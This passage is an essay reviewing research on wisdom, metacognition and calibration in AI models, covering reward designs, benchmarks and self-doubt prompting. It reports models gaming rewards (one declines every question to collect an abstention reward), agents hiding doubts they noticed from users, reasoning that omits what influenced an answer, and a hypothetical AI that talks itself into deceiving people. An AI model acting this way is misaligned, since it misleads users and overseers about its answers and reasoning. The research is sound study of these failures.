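| Deferring to expertise | Asks what the father wants | 0 |
| Deferring to expertise | Recommends the care home | 0 |

This penalises a model that names the right skill and then ignores it. But a model could still settle on an answer first, attach the label that usually goes with it, and get the same reward. Trainers could make this harder by varying the message. The advice should change if the father has said he would rather move than be a burden, but not if the only new fact is the brother's age. A model that passes many such tests is at least using the father's wishes, whatever label it attaches.

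The second design also slows learning. A common training method has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, the model learns nothing. A model choosing at random among six skills and three possible answers would pick the rewarded pair once in 18 attempts on average. The probability that a group of eight attempts would all miss is (17/18)⁸, or 63%. If the model only had to name the skill, the probability would be (5/6)⁸, or 23%.

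Both designs require someone to decide what is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing the model with a wise human or judging whether its explanations are acceptable, but either way the model could learn to produce what the judge approves of. Both designs are still proposals, and the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* lists working with industry on computational models of human wisdom among the next steps.

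### Six ideas for building wiser systems

Johnson and colleagues also list six design ideas, which they describe as speculative. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), shows that developers have already built parts of most of them.

**Checkpoints** would make a model stop at set points and measure its own uncertainty. If its confidence fell below a threshold, it would try again or look for outside verification. Developers have tested versions with narrower purposes. Xiang and colleagues built one that detects when a model has reasoned enough, which shortened its reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy. Another system decides when an AI agent should ask a human expert for help. Checkpoints won't catch a wrong answer if the model is confident in it.

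**Reliability tags** would record how trustworthy each source of information is, and the system would lower a source's rating when its claims turned out to be false. For example, a system might start by treating a website as if 8 of its first 10 claims had been right. If the next five were all wrong, the rating would fall from 80% to 8/15, or 53%. Johnson and colleagues cite no existing system that does this. Some systems check whether the documents they retrieve are relevant, but they can do that without tracking each source's past errors. The method also depends on finding out which claims were false, so it would rarely lower the rating of a source with mistaken views about ethics.

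**A controller** would choose among strategies and leave another part of the system to carry them out. Several controllers exist. Haque's picks a style of reasoning for each problem, such as a single chain of steps or a branching tree, and it worked on a very small model with about 80 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Ha and colleagues trained reasoning and control as separate components, which improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning. These controllers choose among ways of solving a problem, so their success is weak evidence that a controller could make a different kind of choice, such as whether to defer to a doctor or look for a compromise.

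**Thinking aloud** is already standard in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Johnson and colleagues also want models to describe their choice of strategy, and want tools that show users where the model was uncertain. Plunkett and colleagues found that training can make models better at describing quantitatively how they made a decision. This doesn't establish whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer.

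**Debate** would require an answer to survive cross-examination by other models. Developers have built many systems in which models criticise one another, and Liu and colleagues report gains in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Evidence is mixed on whether models sensibly reassess their own positions during an adversarial debate. A model can also learn by imitating discussion. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* reports that a small model first trained on simulated conversations between several agents reached its best accuracy sooner than a copy without this training, though the copy eventually caught up.

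**Offline review** would give a model time between tasks to replay past work, compare alternative lines of reasoning and update its calibration. Developers have tested ways for models to learn from past work. Didolkar and colleagues compiled a "behavior handbook" from a model's earlier reasoning, which let it use less text without losing accuracy. Cheng and colleagues gave a model a shared memory of useful rules and past fallacies, which halved the number of attempts it needed. *Architectural Wisdom* argues that an agent needs such memory to learn why its earlier reasoning failed.

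### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Prompting takes fewer resources than any of these ideas. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o the title question after it had answered, borrowing a technique that psychologists use to reduce bias in people.

In one test, the model had to assign words to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara all the words about home and family and John all the words about work. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another test, it answered an exam question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to see whether models admit ignorance. It noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional only after it was asked the same question. In the third, it explained why having too many options puts people off choosing, but mentioned that the effect is disputed only after the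 follow-up question.

Hills ran each test more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The tests show that models can leave out a problem with their answer that they can identify when asked. They don't show that asking a model whether it could be wrong makes its answers more accurate, because Hills did not score accuracy or check what happens when the first answer is right. A model can truthfully reply that it could be wrong whether or not its first answer was right. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right would still get 70 if the follow-up led it to correct 10 wrong answers and abandon 10 right ones.

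*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method in which a model checks whether a prompt contains something likely to bias it, identifies the kind of bias, and rewrites the prompt without it. The biases included following the crowd and fearing losses too much. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, the method gave better average accuracy than other prompting methods.

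According to Liu and colleagues, other prompts help in some ways and harm in others. Telling a model that it is good at judging its own certainty made the confidence it expressed match its internal uncertainty moderately better. Dai found that models, including GPT-5.2, gave more informative confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, where over 75% of responses used just three values. But Advani found that prompts to reflect could harm reasoning models with fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which corrected some errors and introduced others. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to report their confidence could make them easier to talk out of what they believed, which suggests that a prompt meant to make a model humble may instead make it too unsure of itself.

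### Rewarding accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries things and earns rewards, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model knows, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They subtracted a penalty from the reward, (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and *q*² if it was wrong.

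If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term disappears when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is largest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it states 70% and only 0.40 if it states 100%.

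Damani and colleagues tested the method, RLCR, on Qwen2.5-7B and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, with accuracy at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On maths problems, the error was 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.10 after RLCR. RLCR also helped on unfamiliar kinds of question, though much less. On these, the model trained with RLCR on the paragraph questions had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training.

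In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison on three models and added their own method. They trained the models on maths, then tested them on other subjects, including trivia and science. Each cell gives accuracy on those other subjects, followed by calibration error.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5%, 0.49 | 51.4%, 0.34 | 46.0%, 0.44 |
| Ordinary | 47.6%, 0.50 | 47.2%, 0.48 | 40.5%, 0.53 |
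| RLCR | 46.0%, 0.20 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 42.1%, 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3%, 0.16 | 51.6%, 0.17 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

Both methods greatly reduced overconfidence, but models can lose some accuracy in the subject used for training. On maths, the Llama model got 59.5% right after ordinary training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC.

A model can also be well calibrated on average and still fail to give its wrong answers less confidence than its right ones. On the unfamiliar subjects, Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 54% of the time after either method, where chance is 50%. Training had mostly lowered its confidence in all its answers. Qwen3-8B did better, at 69% after RL-ARC.

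RL-ARC does not solve the problem of rewarding outputs, because nobody checks the model's reasoning. Instead, the model rates its confidence in its own reasoning. The method penalises a gap between that rating and the model's confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. A model that reached a right answer through bad reasoning would therefore earn the full reward by expressing complete confidence in both.

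Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Training raised the correlation between prediction and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. Confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to those in training, but on less similar ones it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. On such questions, a model that reliably picks the same wrong answer would therefore be confident about it. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect these errors because it has access only to its own beliefs. They didn't test large models or let the models reason before answering, so the limit may not apply to more capable systems.

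### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also use rewards to teach a model when to decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty for an error. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For help with homework, λ might be 1, and the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. For a medical diagnosis, λ might be 100, and the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

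*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with λ set to 1. When Llama3.1-8B had documents to consult, the training cut its wrong answers on a set of factual questions from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model declined to answer 84.5% of the time. This tendency to decline didn't carry over to school maths problems, where it declined only 2.7% of the time. A model trained on examples to say "I don't know" declined 91.3% of the same problems.

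A small change in the reward can ruin the result. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each cell in the table lists the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a test of about 100 questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
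|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

When declining a question earned a reward of 0.3, the Granite model declined every question. Before training it got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering them all would have earned an average of −0.06, while declining them all earned 0.3. To do better, it would have had to identify the questions it had more than a 65% chance of getting right. The reward was meant to encourage humility, but the model could earn it without judging any question. Qwen, which was more accurate before training, gave fewer right answers afterward, but 82% of the answers it gave were right, up from 67.5%.

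Abstention rewards can also interfere with learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model that is mostly wrong early in training learns to decline before it has learned to answer. Conversely, on open-ended maths problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model almost never said "I don't know" at the start of training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward and it never learned to abstain.

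Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the quality of the model's reasoning, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues want. The simple reward generally worked better. This suggests that it is difficult to reward reasoning well, but it doesn't rule out the approach, since factual questions may need little reasoning.

All these rewards also require questions with known right answers. Trainers can penalise a model for naming the wrong capital city, but they have no agreed way to mark its advice about the father with dementia. They could train a model on factual questions and hope that it becomes appropriately humble about dilemmas too. Wei and colleagues' results on maths show that the habit can carry over to a new subject, but maths problems also have right answers. Yax and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because dilemmas are very different from most factual questions.

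### Can current models plan and reflect?

Johnson and colleagues raise the possibility that no training will be enough. They suspect that evolution largely built human metacognition into the brain, whereas people learn rules of thumb from experience. If so, training today's models in metacognition might be like trying to teach a squirrel to speak by talking to it. They also point out that a language model passes information through its layers in only one direction and predicts one word at a time without explicitly planning ahead, though they acknowledge that models do some planning, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

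The claim that current models can't plan is out of date. Reasoning models write out a plan, and that text goes back in at the first layer, so conclusions from later layers can influence earlier layers on the next pass. Agents divide a task into parts, carry them out and change course when something fails. Liu and colleagues describe agents that choose strategies adaptively and handle new situations better when developers add metacognitive monitoring, though agents still sometimes get stuck in loops.

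The doubt about reflection has more support. Models can report and even control some of their internal activity, but only a small part of it. In some experiments, researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects anything, which it does only sometimes and not reliably. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve self-assessment either. Sha and colleagues found that the most accurate reasoning models were not always the best at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though the study tested only tasks that involve manipulating digits.

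Some developers have changed the architecture. SAGE-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, has extra components for analysing its reasoning afterwards. Liu and colleagues say that such designs generally maintain or improve reasoning, but that the evidence for them can be limited. Models with standard architectures have learned to question their reasoning, give more accurate confidence estimates and decline questions they can't answer when training rewarded those habits or their results. For problems like the one about the father, the lack of a trustworthy reward therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the architecture.

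## How wise are current AI models?

Testing a model for wisdom is hard, as is training it, because someone has to decide what counts as a wise answer. Researchers don't seem to have published any study that compares AI models' scores with people's on the Berlin interview or Grossmann's task. They have instead tested related abilities, such as giving moral advice and recognising when one might be wrong. Readers often rate models' advice as highly as an expert's. Models are less good at admitting doubt, and it isn't clear that newer ones are improving.

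### Testing a machine for wisdom

Johnson and colleagues would start with the tasks psychologists give people, in which someone reflects on a dilemma and trained raters score the reflections. Testers would need new dilemmas, because the models' training data probably includes the published ones, along with discussions of what makes an answer wise. The new dilemmas would also need plenty of detail, because a wise adviser has to be able to pick out the facts that matter, and the writer of a three-line summary of a family quarrel has already done that. Human experts could score the answers, or other models could if their scores agreed with one another.

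Scoring has to cover a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Suppose a man asks two models whether to lend his brother £5,000, and both advise against it. The first does so because the man, when asked about earlier loans, said his brother had gambled them away. The second advises everyone against lending to relatives. A tester who scored only the advice would give both the same mark, and would miss that the second model would also advise against lending to a brother who needed the money for an operation.

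The rules for scoring people could also inflate a model's score. Grossmann's coders give top marks on a theme for two in-depth mentions, and a model can write two paragraphs on every theme in seconds. A fair comparison would require answers of the same length from people and models. Testers could also change the important facts of a case, as trainers might with the father with dementia, and see whether the advice changes.

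Johnson and colleagues also want tests to include dilemmas that an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. For example, an agent working for an electricity company might be ordered in January to disconnect everyone who is two months behind on their bills. A model could write a thoughtful essay about what a human employee should do and still carry out the order. Johnson and colleagues don't think any test can replace experience of how a system behaves in the world, so they want developers to introduce such systems slowly.

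### Can models do the scoring?

An early study suggests that models can recognise wise reasoning in people's writing. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on accounts of a workplace conflict by 347 Canadian and American adults. When checking the accounts for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise, the models agreed with expert coders more than 80% of the time.

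The best models had a median kappa of 0.80, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If two coders each marked a theme as present in half the texts at random, they would agree on 50% of them. If they instead agreed on 90%, that would be four-fifths of the way from 50% to 100%, for a kappa of 0.8. The two best classifiers, including GPT-4, were somewhat worse at identifying intellectual humility than the other themes.

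This could make large tests of wisdom much cheaper. But people wrote these texts, and a model may score another model's polished prose less accurately, for instance by favouring writing like its own. Recognising humility in someone's account of an argument at work also doesn't require being humble.

### Advice that readers like

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's answers about as highly as the experts', or higher, for scientific quality and empathy. They couldn't tell which answers came from the AI, but they gave better marks to those they believed an expert had written. Scientific American describes a study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues in which 900 people rated moral advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at least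 as highly as an expert ethicist's.

Models also do well on tests of understanding emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies. Unlike the Berlin problems, these tests have an answer key.

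These results make it hard to argue that models lack the knowledge a good adviser needs. They are weaker evidence about judgement, because the raters only read the advice and nobody checked how things turned out for the letter-writers. Some of the advice may also have scored well because it was agreeable.

Questionnaires are even less informative. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports that nine families of models averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom on a questionnaire about ethical dilemmas. The GPT models scored 92.3, Claude 89.3 and Llama 87.4. We can learn very little about which models are wise from scores this similar.

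### Are models good at moral reasoning?

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, is a more demanding test. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, a professional philosopher wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as naming everyone the decision affects. The model being tested writes an analysis, and another model checks it against the list. The best models met only about 60–75% of the criteria, weighted by importance, which Chiu and colleagues took as a sign of limited moral reasoning.

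Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test was unfair, because an analysis that develops one line of argument well will leave out many relevant points, even if its writer could have identified them. They therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4 covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%. The same models' analyses had scored between 68% and 72%.

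The models' answers also included points that the philosophers hadn't made. Zhu and Lazar chose 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared the philosophers' lists with those of 11 models. They counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only a philosopher made. Many of the models' extra points were about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective (829, compared with 285 from philosophers). So the models' answers reflect the idea that a good moral analysis should be humble, though the analyses themselves may not be.

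Zhu and Lazar then examined the criteria. The philosophers had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many were narrower. Some combined several requirements, such as mentioning a consideration and explaining how it affects the whole argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% of criteria that it classified as too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Every model scored higher with the revised criteria.

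| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

This is a good argument that the original scores were too low, but the new ones may be too high. Broader criteria are easier to meet, and the two models that changed them were among those tested. The long lists have a similar problem, because a model isn't penalized for including points that don't matter.

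Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion parameters and would run on a laptop, yet it scores within a point of GPT-5.4 on the rewritten criteria. Either moral reasoning takes very little capability or, as seems more likely, the test mostly checks whether an analysis mentions the right things. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that criteria of this kind can't show whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. No philosopher wrote an analysis for the same judge to score, so nobody knows whether a person would score higher than 70%.

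### Adapting to the case

A wise adviser should respond to the facts that matter in a case and ignore the rest, but models have trouble with both. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models contradicted their own moral judgements when researchers slightly reworded a question or asked it in another language. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear-cut cases.

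Models can also miss changes that do matter. *CLASH (2025)* tested whether models could judge high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of different characters. Some characters changed their values partway through, and models struggled to adapt. In each of the Qwen, GPT and Claude families, models that reason at length did better on the test overall than ordinary models.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on a scale of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment to reasoning from general principles. People usually reason at different stages in different dilemmas, but the models' average stage varied only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* concludes that models use the same style of moral talk whatever the problem.

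The scores don't justify so strong a conclusion, because two answers can appeal to principles equally often and still address quite different facts. But the finding does show that a tester can't tell from an answer's high moral tone whether the model has thought about the case.

### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Johnson and colleagues point out that most tests of machine metacognition, including work that Steyvers and Peters reviewed in 2025, concern calibration. It is easier to measure than the perspectival skills because the questions have right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives its confidence each time:

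| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. A user who relies only on the answers with 95% confidence would expect 3 mistakes in 60 but get 12.

The small open models that Lee and Lee tested were much worse than this before any calibration training, but these results provide little evidence about the leading systems.

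Some questions have no answer, and a model that knows its limits should decline them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on such questions in *AbstentionBench* (2025). Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining. Models with extra training in reasoning were 24% worse at this on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science questions. The result isn't surprising, since such training usually rewards lucky guesses.

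### Noticing a problem and not mentioning it

An AI agent is a model with software that lets it search the web, run programs and work in many steps. People often read only its final answer, so doubts that come up along the way don't help them unless the agent reports them. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report such doubts.

The researchers looked for questions that each model answered confidently but wrongly, then let the agent research the answer. For example, an agent might start with a figure of 78.4% and find a source that gives 71.2%. A humble agent would notice the conflict, look for more evidence, and tell the user if it couldn't resolve the conflict. Another model, GPT-5, read the transcripts and judged whether the agents had noticed conflicts and admitted doubt.

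Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was very good at the first step, noticing conflicts. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, it scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. It got about 55% of the 116 questions right. When its answer was wrong, it never told the user that there was any doubt.

GPT-5 did badly on a simpler test, in which the researchers supplied two contradictory passages with each question. It answered 3.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when the passages agreed, and expressed uncertainty in only 3.3% of its wrong answers. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, was correct just as rarely but expressed uncertainty in 68.0% of its wrong answers. The two models answered partly different questions, because each was given questions that matched its own beliefs.

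Across all the agents and sets of questions, higher accuracy went with fewer admissions of doubt. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks that reward guessing may be responsible. The trend is uncertain because some of the rates are based on very few answers. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, Claude Code got 9 of 11 questions right and admitted doubt in one of its two wrong answers, which gives it a rate of 50%. The researchers also compared different models running on different software, so they can't separate the effects of the two. When people checked a sample of GPT-5's judgements, they agreed with 70% of those about noticing conflicts and 72% of those about admitting doubt.

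Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. These are the results on MoNaCo, whose questions can require combining facts from dozens of documents:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Admits doubt when wrong, before | Admits doubt when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.1% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 60.7% |
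| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 44.9% |

A user might well accept this trade. The share of questions that GPT-5 answered wrongly without any warning fell from roughly 69% (0.699 × 0.984) before the instruction to about 30% (0.768 × 0.393) after it. These figures are approximate because MoNaCo gives partial credit for numbers that are nearly right.

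However, the researchers measured admissions of doubt only in wrong answers. An agent that ended every answer with "you may want to check this" would score 100%, even though its warnings wouldn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. To tell whether the instruction made GPT-5 humbler or just more inclined to add caveats, one would need to know how often it also cast doubt on its right answers.

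### Judgement when the answer comes late

Researchers often have to choose which idea to pursue long before anyone can tell whether it was a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model picked the proposal that experts preferred 60% of the time, while the estimate for people was 77%. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

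Models look much better in *TasteVal* (October 2026) by Jaffe and Sherburn. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

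The two tests don't contradict each other. In TasteVal, each experiment produces a result, so a model that chooses badly soon finds out and can try something else. In TASTE, the model has to judge a proposal without seeing its results. TASTE also uses experts' preferences to define the right answers, and the experts may sometimes be wrong. Decisions about how to live or what is valuable are more like TASTE in both respects. Rapid progress at choosing experiments is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at such decisions.

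### Does stated doubt reflect the model's reasoning?

A model may write "I may be wrong about this" because it has found a weakness in its argument, or only because it has learned that careful people write such things. Reading its reasoning doesn't always settle the question, because the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

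A model's expressions of doubt can also have no effect on its conclusions. In *CLASH*, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 wrote in their reasoning that an action "might be acceptable" but still gave a definite verdict. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency (2026)*, language models and human experts assessed cases of neurodevelopmental disorders and filled in a questionnaire about intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, but models that scored as humbler did not make more consistent decisions. The models' scores were so similar that a link would have been hard to detect, but the experts' scores varied much more and weren't linked to consistency either.

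Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite problem on BrowseComp. Its reasoning contained real signs of trouble that its answers left out, so a monitor could have caught much of the doubt only by reading the whole transcript. Transcripts are therefore worth checking even though models sometimes leave out what influenced them.

A model's doubt can be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reasoned. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* points out that people often judge their own performance from cues, such as how hard the task looks or how easily an answer came to them, without observing their own thinking. A model could similarly learn that it tends to get questions about obscure chemistry wrong, and lower its confidence on them. That would help a user decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't show what is wrong with the model's argument, because the model's confidence would be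 just as low if the argument were sound.

### Are more capable models humbler?

Larger models generally do better on tests of rationality. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this by testing models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 on tasks from psychology, economics and game theory. But rationality in this sense isn't wisdom. In one of the paper's public goods games, a model scores as more rational by keeping more of its money, whereas Grossmann and colleagues had treated giving more in such a game as the sign of wise deliberation.

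The evidence on humility and moral reasoning is mixed. On MoReBench's original criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost ten points higher than the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Sun and colleagues supplied contradictory passages, Qwen3.5-27B expressed doubt in 49.3% of its wrong answers and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 35.0%, but GPT-5 hardly ever did. Extra training in reasoning helped models understand other perspectives in CLASH but made them worse at declining unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench.

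None of these studies tested several generations of one developer's models on the same measure of humility, so they can't establish a trend. But they give reason to doubt that humility comes automatically with capability. Over the same period, models went from struggling with school maths to proving famous conjectures, and a comparable improvement in humility would be visible even in patchy data.

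A model's humility also depends heavily on its instructions. One short instruction raised the rate at which GPT-5 expressed doubt on MoNaCo from 1.6% to 60.7% without making it more capable. Developers could probably get much of the same effect through training, but a user who wanted only confident answers could just as easily remove it with another instruction.

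## Would wise metacognition stop an AI from acting on a mistaken philosophical conclusion?

Wise metacognition would probably stop an AI from acting on some mistaken philosophical conclusions. To stop the most dangerous errors, the AI would have to know how often its own reasoning misleads it and hold back even when it felt sure. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that wise AI would be safer, but they don't discuss an AI that has reasoned its way to a false view of what is right. Their argument needs several extra steps to cover that case.

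### Aligning AI to strategies instead of values

Johnson and colleagues think the main danger for now is that systems people rely on will simply fail, like a shoddy surgical robot or a biased parole algorithm. Metacognition should help, because a system whose confidence is accurate can focus its checks on the decisions most likely to go wrong.

Johnson and colleagues then consider the fear that a machine far more capable than any human could destroy humanity by pursuing the wrong goal. Goals that developers fix in advance are likely to contain mistakes or go out of date, and a powerful system might be hard to stop. The usual remedy is alignment, making an AI's goals match those of its users. Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what those goals should be. Some people want a chatbot only to be accurate, while others also want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. People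 who agree that well-being matters still disagree about whether to increase the average or the total, or to care for the whole biosphere. Moral views have also changed greatly in recent history, so an AI built around today's values might hold back later improvements.

They would therefore align AI to good reasoning strategies instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, where the AI doesn't take an action that risks harm according to any one of several human norms, even when those norms conflict. To follow this strategy, the AI has to find out what the norms are and not be too sure that it has understood them.

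The other half of Johnson and colleagues' proposal is for AI to join governments and markets, as a new kind of agent, in channelling people's conflicting interests into something more useful. Humans and machines would then keep adjusting their values towards a shared reflective equilibrium, in which general principles fit with judgements about particular cases.

The bias toward inaction would stop the health-budget system that decides it may sacrifice a few patients to increase total happiness. Most people have a norm against killing patients, and the rule applies even if the system is certain of its argument and doesn't share that norm. The rule is harder to apply to the rest of the budget, because moving money from dialysis to vaccines harms some patients, leaving it where it is harms others, and either choice violates somebody's norm. Unless developers specify which norms count and how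 much risk is too much, a system that followed the rule strictly couldn't approve any budget.

### Extending the argument to philosophical errors

Johnson and colleagues write about badly specified goals and disagreement over values. An AI could also start with acceptable goals and then talk itself into a false philosophical conclusion. For wise metacognition to protect people from that, five things need to be true:

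1. A capable AI will sometimes reach mistaken philosophical conclusions.
2. Some of these conclusions will affect what it does.
3. Wise metacognition will lead it to doubt them.
4. Its doubts will keep it from drastic action.
5. Holding back will turn out better than acting.

We have good reason to expect an AI to reach some mistaken philosophical conclusions. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. Philosophers disagree about most major questions, so if those questions have right answers, many philosophers are wrong. Cotton-Barratt's example of a possible AI error is acausal trade, in which two agents who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. Nobody has settled whether this makes sense. A superintelligent system running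 much of the world could make a large mistake by engaging in it or by refusing to.

A philosophical conclusion could change how an AI behaves. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and begins deceiving people. But he also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. The most worrying mistakes are those that can't be undone.

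The other three premises are less secure, and the premise about doubt depends on some arithmetic.

### How much should a convincing argument count?

Suppose the health-budget system assigns a 2% probability to the view that sacrificing patients for the greater total is permissible. It then finds an argument for that view and can't see anything wrong with it. How much should the argument raise that probability?

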